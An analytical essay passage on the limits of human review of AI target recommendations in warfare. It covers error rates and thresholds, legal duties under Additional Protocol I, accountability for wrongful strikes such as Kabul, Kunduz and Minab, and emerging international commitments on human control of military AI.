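On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The people watching had followed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and apparently mistook the water containers he loaded into his car for explosives. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, at first called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake almost three weeks later, after New York Times reporters had visited the scene and studied security-camera footage.

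As far as anyone has reported, the mistake was a human one, and it came to light because it happened in a capital full of journalists. Most bombed buildings get no such attention. Aerial images can show that a house has collapsed, but they seldom show who was in it.

This makes it hard to know what p is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 strikes are wrong and investigators discover 10 of them. The force's records then show an error rate of 1 percent, so a commander believes that p is 99 percent, well above the 91 percent threshold, when it is actually 90 percent, just below it. Engineers who retrain the model on these records will also train it to classify 90 wrong strikes as right, and reviewers will learn from experience that those strikes were right.

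The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would help a little. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require military AI systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because someone has already found the error. But the repository could not include errors that nobody has found. The draft also puts a testing office in charge of checking reliability, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds.

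### Nobody to object

A cardholder can tell the bank it has made a mistake, but the family in a wrongly labelled shed does not know the shed has been nominated as a target. An armed force has a good reason not to tell them, because the same message would warn the enemy whenever the nomination was right.

Most complaints a reviewer hears are about targets she rejected. A battalion that comes under fire from a launcher she spared will tell her, but she may never hear about a target she wrongly approved. This adds to the pressure to approve.

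Armed forces have partial substitutes for an appeal. They keep lists of places they must not strike, and hospitals and aid agencies send them coordinates in advance. This protects people who know how to register and who stay in one place, but not a farmer whose water tanker resembles a launcher. A force can also assign people in the strike team to actively question its conclusions, as the Air Force inspector general who reviewed the Kabul strike recommended.

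### An enemy who chooses the cases

Banks and armed forces both face opponents who try to deceive them, but an armed force may learn about a new trick only by killing the wrong people. A bank sees a fraudster's new trick many times and learns about it from disputes within weeks, losing money in the meantime.

Researchers trying to fool machine-learning models have found images that mislead a model but not a person. Amoroso and colleagues see this as a reason to keep a human as a safeguard, because people and models have partly complementary weaknesses. The argument is good for such images but weaker for decoys, which armies have long built to deceive people.

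The enemy can also make a model's flags less reliable without causing new errors. Suppose a district contains 100 launchers and 100 water tankers, and the model flags 95 percent of the launchers and 5 percent of the tankers. It flags 95 launchers and 5 tankers, so a flagged truck has a 95 percent chance of being a launcher. The enemy then hides 80 launchers in tunnels. The model now flags 19 launchers and the same 5 tankers, and the chance falls to 79 percent. That is well below the threshold, although the model works as it did in testing.

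A reviewer would probably not notice the change, because each picture looks the same as before. To correct for it, she would need to know roughly how many launchers are still in the open, which the enemy is trying to keep secret.

### The price of a wrong strike

When p is exactly 91 percent, a commander makes about ten right strikes for every wrong one, and the benefit of the ten just offsets the harm of the one. Whether anyone should accept that depends on the assumption that a wrong strike does ten times as much harm as a right one does good. In targeting, unlike in medicine, most of the benefit goes to one side and most of the harm to other people. The attacker sets the ratio of harm to benefit, and the families near the shed would probably choose a much higher one.

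Even a right strike can kill bystanders. Let K be the harm to them, and assume for simplicity that it is the same whether or not the target is right. Striking is then worth pB − (1 − p)H − K, and it is better than doing nothing when:

p > (H + K) / (H + B)

The table gives the threshold for different values of H, with B set to 1.

| Harm of a wrong strike (H) | Threshold with no bystanders | Threshold when K is 0.5 |
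|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 83% |
| 10 | 91% | 95% |
| 50 | 98% | 99% |

If K is as large as B, no degree of certainty is enough. In Gaza, the reported limit for a junior militant was 15 civilian deaths. A strike at that limit could therefore pass this test only if the attacker valued killing the militant more than all 15 civilian lives.

### When not striking also kills

The formula can also give a threshold that is far too low. Suppose a launcher would kill five people in a nearby town if it fired, while a strike on a water tanker would kill its driver and a farm worker. If every life counts equally, H is 2 and B is 5, and the threshold is 2/7, or about 29 percent. Under the formula, the commander should attack any truck whose chance of being a launcher is above that, even if it is probably a water tanker.

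The law of war does not let armed forces freely trade some lives for others, though some people would accept that trade when waiting would lead to more deaths on average. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, armed forces that are in doubt must treat a person as a civilian and presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not a military target. The protocol sets no percentage for how much doubt triggers these rules, and governments disagree about the threshold.

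The legal rule nonetheless differs in structure from the threshold rule. A commander weighs the harm to bystanders against the military advantage only after the target itself has been judged lawful. In the terms used here, p must first meet a minimum that a larger B cannot lower, and then also satisfy the calculation above. If that minimum were 90 percent, the commander could not attack the truck with p at 29 percent, however many people the rockets might kill.

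This protects people from being attacked on a guess just because the feared threat is large. The drawback is that some trucks a commander spares at 60 percent will turn out to be launchers and will fire. But the commander usually has other options besides striking or doing nothing, such as warning the town, sending a patrol or moving an air-defence battery.

### Stakes hidden in routine work

A bank analyst reviewing a payment knows that her decision will block or release it, but someone who labels images for a military database may not know how the labels will be used. Suppose that in March, software suggests that a shed is a weapons store. An analyst updating a map accepts this after a glance, because nobody is planning to attack the district and a mistake seems harmless. In November, rockets come from the district, and the software nominates the shed as a target because of the database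 entry. The commander sees that a human analyst confirmed the entry in March, and she may take this as independent evidence.

The same can happen with a damage assessment. Software reports that half a building is still standing, and an analyst accepts the report as routine. The report then becomes the reason for a second strike, perhaps while rescuers are searching the rubble. In both cases the best chance to override the software came early, when the person reviewing its output had little reason to think that lives depended on the decision.

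Telling analysts to treat every label as a matter of life and death would take a great deal of their time. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and one label in 200, right or wrong, later becomes the ground for a strike. Checking all 1,000 for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours. Only five would lead to a strike, and on average 0.5 of those strikes would rest on a wrong label. Checking just those five when someone cites them in a target nomination would take 50 minutes.

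A database could therefore mark such entries as unverified for targeting and block any nomination based on them until a second analyst has checked the original image. This works only if the image is still available and the second analyst does not treat the first one's click as confirmation. Some errors will still be easier to catch early, while the source who reported the weapons store is available to answer questions.

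Public opinion may also focus on the last step. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. In every country, they preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones. Among the lethal uses, support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force received the least support in every country.

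The average rating for fully autonomous lethal force was below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89, so most people did not necessarily reject it. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but the middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4.) The question described a defensive system, and an offensive one might have been rated lower.

The survey classes the use of AI to find enemy supply routes in satellite images as non-lethal decision support, although supply routes are obvious targets for air strikes. Another question covered the use of AI to identify targets for future air strikes, but not how long a person would examine each one, so the results cannot show whether people would accept a 20-second review.

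Respondents who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less supportive of fully autonomous lethal force. But this objection had almost no relation to support for the six uses overall, and belief in the general benefits of AI mattered most there. A government may therefore meet less public resistance if it keeps a human approver, even one with little to do, than if it removes the role. The survey did not include Israel, Russia or Ukraine, where people have more direct experience of these systems.

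### Checks that grow with the stakes

Armed forces often require more senior approval when they expect a strike to kill more civilians. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them. The review may have been a formality, or it may have discouraged commanders from submitting weak proposals.

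A scale that sets the rank of the approving officer by expected harm to bystanders does not account for the chance that the target is wrong. A man driving alone through a desert has no bystanders, so a fairly junior officer may be able to approve the strike. If the software has misidentified him, the strike kills a civilian. A bad estimate of bystander harm can also send the decision to an officer who is too junior, as when phone data make a crowded district look empty. A force could partly address these problems by also requiring senior approval whenever the identification rests on one source or on a statistical link.

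Two-person rules add another check. In American missile crews, two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile, which protects against an accident or a rogue officer. It does not protect against a mistaken order, because the officers verify only that the order is authentic and do not check whether the attack it responds to is real. A second reviewer of a target nomination has the same limitation if her only task is to confirm that the file is complete.

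Several people may have to agree to a strike, but any one of them can abort it. Suppose four people watch the final approach. Each would notice a wrong target 20 percent of the time and mistakenly call off 2 percent of lawful strikes. If their errors were independent, together they would stop 59 percent of wrong strikes and 8 percent of lawful ones, which is about as good as the single careful reviewer in earlier examples. But people who watch the same video tend to miss the same things, and junior crew members have to feel free to speak.

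### Promises about nuclear weapons

The threshold rule is unusable for nuclear weapons. If a mistaken launch were a million times as bad as a correct one is good, p, the probability that a launch is correct, would have to exceed 99.9999 percent. Testers would need about three million readings without an error just to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a warning system raises fewer than one false alarm per million readings. They also can't test whether the system would detect a real nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. Instead of relying on the rule, governments have promised that a human will decide whether to launch.

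At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reported that China's official summary made the same point, but it was unclear whether further talks would follow. The statement is a political commitment rather than a treaty.

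Congress put a similar principle into the defence act for 2025. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, available in AGORA, makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These include "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The provision is law, but it only states a policy and sets no penalty or procedure. It covers how people carry out a president's decision, not the information that led to it.

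The Senate committee's draft for 2027 is stricter and would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also ban using AI to choose nuclear targets, which the draft would not. As of 17 November 2026, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version of the act, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

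Donald Trump and Xi may have agreed to something broader in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders believe "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites the account from China's state news agency, in which Xi spoke only in general terms about keeping AI under human control.

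No written statement from the talks includes Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in control of military AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without a timetable. Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

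Even if Bessent's wording were binding, "involved" and "major" would be open to interpretation. An officer who approves a target after 20 seconds is "involved" in the decision, and one strike on a list of a thousand may not count as a "major" action. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people.

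The nuclear promises mostly cover the final decision, and Amoroso and colleagues note that nuclear states have not ruled out using AI to detect launches or to select responses. A false alarm shows why these earlier steps matter. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, since the satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov's job was to assess and pass on warnings, and he had no authority to launch anything, so a promise that only a leader may order a launch would not have prevented the Soviet Union from replacing him with software.

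### From correcting exceptions to justifying approvals

In commerce, people use override mainly to correct exceptions, and they let the software's other decisions stand. This is sensible when an unnoticed error does little harm and the affected customer will probably complain.

In targeting, the burden should be reversed, so that a nomination stays unapproved until a human reviewer can explain why the available evidence makes the target lawful to attack. If she is unsure, has no time or cannot see the evidence, the strike should not go ahead. She would record what identifies the target, how old that information is, whether any of it is independent of the software, and what check could have shown the identification to be wrong. The shed that an analyst labelled in March would fail on the age of the information until someone obtained a new image.

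The Senate committee's draft would require systems to let operators intervene, terminate an action and take manual control. These controls are useful mainly to an operator who already suspects an error. They do not require anyone to have a positive reason for a strike before approving it.

Written reasons can become a formality, as they did when hospital doctors dismissed allergy alerts by picking meaningless reasons from a menu. So a force would still have to test its reviewers with target nominations it knows to be wrong. But unlike a click, a written reason gives investigators something to compare with the evidence.

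The obvious objection is that none of this would work in air defence or a high-intensity war. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating" because of current threats and lessons from the war with Iran. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports his example of a space-based interceptor that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch. Nobody could write a justification for each shot in that time.

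A commander would have to justify using such a system before the attack, explaining why she is switching it on, where and for how long, what it may engage and how it will avoid civil aircraft. The threshold for firing at an incoming missile can be low, because a mistaken shot at debris wastes only an interceptor. It has to be much higher where airliners fly, as the deaths on Iran Air Flight 655 showed. Michael himself said that policy must account for "different risk levels", and by that reasoning, rules that allow faster decisions about missiles do not justify deciding faster whether to strike houses.

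The exception could still spread. Senator Joni Ernst, who chaired the hearing, said the Pentagon was connecting AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions faster than the directive was designed to handle. The Pentagon had requested about $55 billion for its autonomous warfare group in 2027, up from $225 million the year before.

In high-intensity war, the main difficulty is the number of targets, since many of them will not disappear within minutes. Ten minutes of justification for each of 1,000 targets a day takes about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Adding them would roughly double the 20-person cell that the 18th Airborne Corps used in its exercises, but the total would still be a small fraction of the 2,000 people in the Iraq war cell. One justification could also cover a column of tanks on an open road, because the same evidence applies to all of them, whereas ten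 houses need ten separate justifications.

Some fleeting targets will still escape, and soldiers or civilians will sometimes die because a commander waited. If a truck is about to fire, she may have to decide with whatever evidence she has, and the rules should allow this as far as the law does. But she should have evidence that the threat is urgent, such as a raised launch rail, and not only a general belief that the enemy moves quickly.

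## What the law asks of the person who approves, and who answers for an error

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The law of war sets no minimum time for reviewing a target. A later treaty on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account.

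A commander who sees a launcher with its rail raised may have done everything feasible to verify the target within a minute. For a shed that has stood for years, she would usually need to get a new image and find out who listed it as a weapons store. Article 57 also covers people who plan attacks, so the staff who nominate the shed share this duty. The engineer who set the model's confidence threshold a year earlier probably doesn't share it, even though that choice may have caused the error.

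The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the protocol. Boothby's *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) nonetheless considers them bound by the protocol's bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the duty to verify as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

A long target list makes checking each target harder, but not necessarily infeasible. US forces struck more than 13,660 targets in the Iran war, according to *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026), a post on a Duke University site. Ten extra minutes on each would have taken about 2,280 hours, which 30 analysts working eight-hour shifts could complete in nine or ten days. A force that chooses when to start a war can do much of this work beforehand for fixed sites, but not for launchers that appear on the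 day of a strike.

### The reasonable commander

Courts judge proportionality by asking what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, because the law gives no formula. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him there. In 2003, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. A commander therefore cannot excuse an error by saying she hadn't read the information she had.

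Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, fears that software will make this standard harder to meet. In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), she accepts that such tools can help protect civilians but warns that they may reduce a legal and moral judgement to arithmetic. Her main example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths below which officers may approve a strike without asking a superior. Officers may start to treat it as the number of deaths the law allows. Software that supplies an estimate for every target within seconds would encourage this.

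Dorsey also expects commanders to anchor on the software's first estimate. Suppose it predicts two civilian deaths, and then a bus stops outside the building, raising the right estimate to ten. A commander who adjusts only halfway from the first figure settles on six. If a general must approve any strike expected to kill more than eight civilians, the commander would not refer this one to him. Over time, officers who always start from the software's figure may also lose the ability to make their own estimates.

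Dorsey shows how these errors could happen, but not how often they do. Her evidence on automation bias includes Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country aircraft experiment, in which participants did not have to weigh civilian deaths. She exaggerates when she writes that deterministic data processing "disallows any kind of uncertainty", since many models report probabilities.

Gary Corn, the former military lawyer, would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence. His approach suggests an objection to Dorsey. Commanders have long used other people's casualty estimates, so using a machine's estimate need not make their judgement unlawful. Dorsey's analysis better supports requiring a commander to have reasons to trust an estimate and to remain able to depart from it than requiring her to work without one.

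### What a commander must know about the system

Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argues that a force that builds AI into targeting must verify the system's accuracy and reliability as part of its duty to verify targets. This is convincing, because an officer cannot properly verify a target with an untested tool.

A model's average accuracy is not enough for a commander to rely on, because accuracy can vary with terrain. Suppose that 900 of a model's 1,000 nominations in tests were correct, or 90 percent. The model was right 864 times out of 900 in open desert, or 96 percent, but only 36 times out of 100 in farming districts, which are full of water tankers. A commander who relied on the 90 percent average in a farming district would be approving mostly wrong targets.

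If the testers had sent her the separate figures, relying on the average would have been unreasonable. If they had reported only the average, she might have acted reasonably while the armed force as a whole had not. She therefore needs to know how the system performs on this kind of target in this kind of place, how old its data are, and what her staff have checked independently. She doesn't need to understand the model's mathematics, just as she doesn't need to understand a radar's electronics.

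The law gives officers an incentive not to ask for error rates, because a prosecutor could later use what they learn against them, and if they never ask they can plead ignorance. The test in the Galić case limits that defence when the figures were available, but not if nobody collected them. Armed forces should therefore give commanders the figures without waiting for them to ask.

### Whether the software needs legal review

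Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A new guided bomb clearly needs such a review, but lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets needs one.

On a narrow reading, "means of warfare" covers only weapons and the equipment that delivers them, so Maven would need no review. Klaudia Klonowska has argued for reviewing decision-support systems under Article 36. This wider reading fits the rule's purpose better, because a bomb may be accurate and lawful even when the software that chooses its targets cannot distinguish tankers from launchers. A practice of attacking anyone above a certain score might also count as a new method of warfare, even if the software is not a weapon.

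The United States has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s, but Directive 3000.09's review requirements do not cover software that is not part of a weapon. States that do review such software will have to decide how often to repeat the review because software, unlike a rifle, can easily be changed after lawyers approve it. An engineer can change a model's confidence threshold in a minute, and in the earlier example, lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 percent raised the share of wrong nominations from 5 to about 16 percent.

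The disagreement over Article 36 may matter less in practice than it appears. If commanders can rely only on tested systems, a force has to do much of the same testing to comply with Article 57. A formal review would still help, because it would give lawyers a chance to stop a system before anyone used it.

### When a wrong approval is a crime

Rona (2026) explains in *The Iranian School Strike* that a commander can break the law of war without committing a war crime. War crimes generally require intent or recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk). In 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military found that some of its personnel had violated the law of war, but it did not consider the attack a war crime because they had not known they were firing at a hospital. Sixteen people faced administrative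 or disciplinary measures, but none were criminally charged.

Courts differ on whether recklessness is a sufficient mental state for a war crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted it for attacks on civilians, but judges at the International Criminal Court have generally required more than recklessness under that court's statute.

Decision support makes this question harder. Suppose a commander knows that one nomination in ten is wrong and approves 100 of them after a glance. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is less than 1 in 30,000, so she is almost certain to approve some wrong strikes without knowing which. A prosecutor could call her approval reckless. A defence lawyer could reply that every commander in a long air campaign knows some strikes will be wrong, and that the law judges each attack separately. The prosecutor's case would be much stronger if the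 commander could have reduced the errors with a short check and chose not to.

### The UN finding on Minab

A UN fact-finding mission had to distinguish negligence from recklessness in its report of 17 September 2026, which dealt in part with the American missile strike that killed more than 150 people at a primary school in Minab. The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (paragraph reproduced in Opinio Juris, *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis*, 2026).

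According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, investigators thought the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target went beyond negligence. They concluded the United States had acted recklessly, "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The school had murals, signs and a playground, and a wall separated it from the neighbouring military complex.

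"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal conviction requires. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that the mission interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, photographs and videos. The mission is not a court and cannot start a prosecution, though courts may use its findings. The United States had not answered the mission's requests for information when it reached its conclusion.

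Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* had drawn the line differently, treating a failure to recognise the school as gross negligence and reserving recklessness for an attacker who knew the school was there and took too few precautions. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of recklessness.

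Some lawyers who are highly critical of the war still find the UN fact-finding mission's reasoning weak. The Opinio Juris article calls the mission's war-crimes analysis unconvincing, although its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes in the war. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

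One difficulty is the word "indiscriminate", which usually describes an attack that is not directed at a specific military objective, but American planners had apparently selected the building that the missiles hit at Minab, mistakenly believing it was military. Another is who was aware of the risk. In a passage quoted by Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission attributes recklessness to "the US", but a criminal court would have to find that a particular person was reckless. The analysts may have assumed that the intelligence was current, and the commander may have assumed that the analysts had checked it.

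The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report and said that its own investigation was still under way. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose, a denial that covers intent but not recklessness.

Völkerrechtsblog, citing press reports, says an internal US account blamed human error rather than the technology. It argues that the two are hard to separate when software shapes the information people use. That is true in general, but it is not evidence that AI caused this error. Amnesty International asked the US inquiry to examine whether AI played a part in the intelligence, the targeting decisions or the precautions, and the Pentagon has published no findings that would settle that question.

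### Superiors, states and suppliers

Military superiors are responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. If the person who approved a strike made an honest mistake, she committed no crime, so her superiors are not responsible under this rule, but they remain responsible for their own decisions. A general who orders 20-second reviews after learning that a tenth of the target nominations are wrong may be more culpable than the officer who conducts the reviews.

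When an error passes from one organisation to another, everyone involved can have an excuse. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had nominated the building as a target, believing it was a Yugoslav arms agency, and military databases did not show that the embassy had moved there. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor saw no basis for holding the aircrew or senior leaders criminally responsible, because others had given them wrong information. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six. If software had nominated the building, the same reasoning could have protected the commander who approved the target.

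The state is the easiest party to hold legally responsible, because a victim does not have to prove that any officer acted with criminal intent. As Human Rights Watch notes, a government that violates the law of war owes full reparation. Enforcing that duty is difficult, since the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. Governments sometimes pay without admitting liability. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, almost eight years after the USS Vincennes shot it down.

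Relatives of some passengers had also sued the companies that built the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed their claims against the companies and the government because US law bars such suits over combat operations. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court had already protected contractors that follow precise specifications approved by the government, provided they disclose any dangers they know of that the government does not. A supplier that hid that its model mistook tankers for launchers would lose *Boyle*'s protection, but *Koohi* might still block a lawsuit. These rulings fit Palantir's position that humans remain responsible for approving targets.

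A government could make suppliers more accountable by writing contracts that require them to report known failures and pay penalties for hiding them. The armed forces would then have a remedy, but victims would not.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. People usually answer for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. But he argued that the maker and the operator of a machine that learns may both lack enough control to deserve blame for its behaviour.

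Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). A programmer who disclosed the weapon's limits is not to blame for its choices, and neither is a commander who could not predict them. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because nobody can punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, since a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

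A commander who approves a strike is responsible for an error she could have discovered. In such cases, defenders of decision support are right that human approval of every strike leaves no gap in responsibility. If she had only 30 seconds and a file containing only a label, people could still blame her because she signed, but they would not have a good reason to.

Johannes Himmelreich offers a better reply in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), where he rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm. The same reasoning applies to decision support, because a commander who cannot judge individual target nominations can still decide whether to use the list at all. She can fairly be held responsible for that decision if she knows the system's error rates and is free to stop using it. Otherwise, responsibility lies mainly with the people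 who withheld the error rates or took away her choice.

Compensation can fill part of any remaining gap in accountability, since a state can pay for a wrongful death without finding an officer guilty. It does not satisfy people who believe someone should be punished, but punishing a commander who could not have known better would be unjust.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that the wrong person will take the blame than that nobody will. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When a complex system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control over the system, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

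One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light led operators to believe that a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it, and the valve was stuck open. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who had acted on misleading information. A commander who sees an old image presented as current would be in a similar position.

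One reply is that the nearest human sometimes deserves the blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But the company's choices still mattered. Investigators also faulted Uber's safety practices, though prosecutors did not charge the company.

Past targeting cases also suggest that commanders seldom take the blame in this way. Nobody faced criminal charges over Kunduz, and the Pentagon disciplined no one for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. With commanders, the greater danger so far seems to be that nobody answers for the error. But Elish is also concerned with how people explain accidents. If an investigation attributes a wrong strike to "human error" and stops there, the database, the software and the review quotas can stay as they were, even if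 no one is punished.

### Where international rules stand

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Dorsey quotes a draft definition from November 2024 that covers systems able to "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without human intervention in these tasks. Decision support falls outside this definition as long as a person decides whether to attack. The definition sets no minimum standard for that decision, so even a 20-second approval could be enough to exclude a system.

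The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. Delegates chose the word "develop" after some objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

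Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Adding decision support to the talks would probably make agreement even harder, because many more armed forces use such software than use autonomous weapons. Dorsey would rather take up decision support in other forums, including the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament.

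The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) covers military AI in general, including decision support. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by late 2024. It calls for legal reviews or similar steps, and for training that helps the people who use or approve these systems understand the systems' limits and avoid automation bias. It is not binding and sets no minimum review time or maximum error rate.

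In 2023, the Netherlands began a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's call to action. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not.
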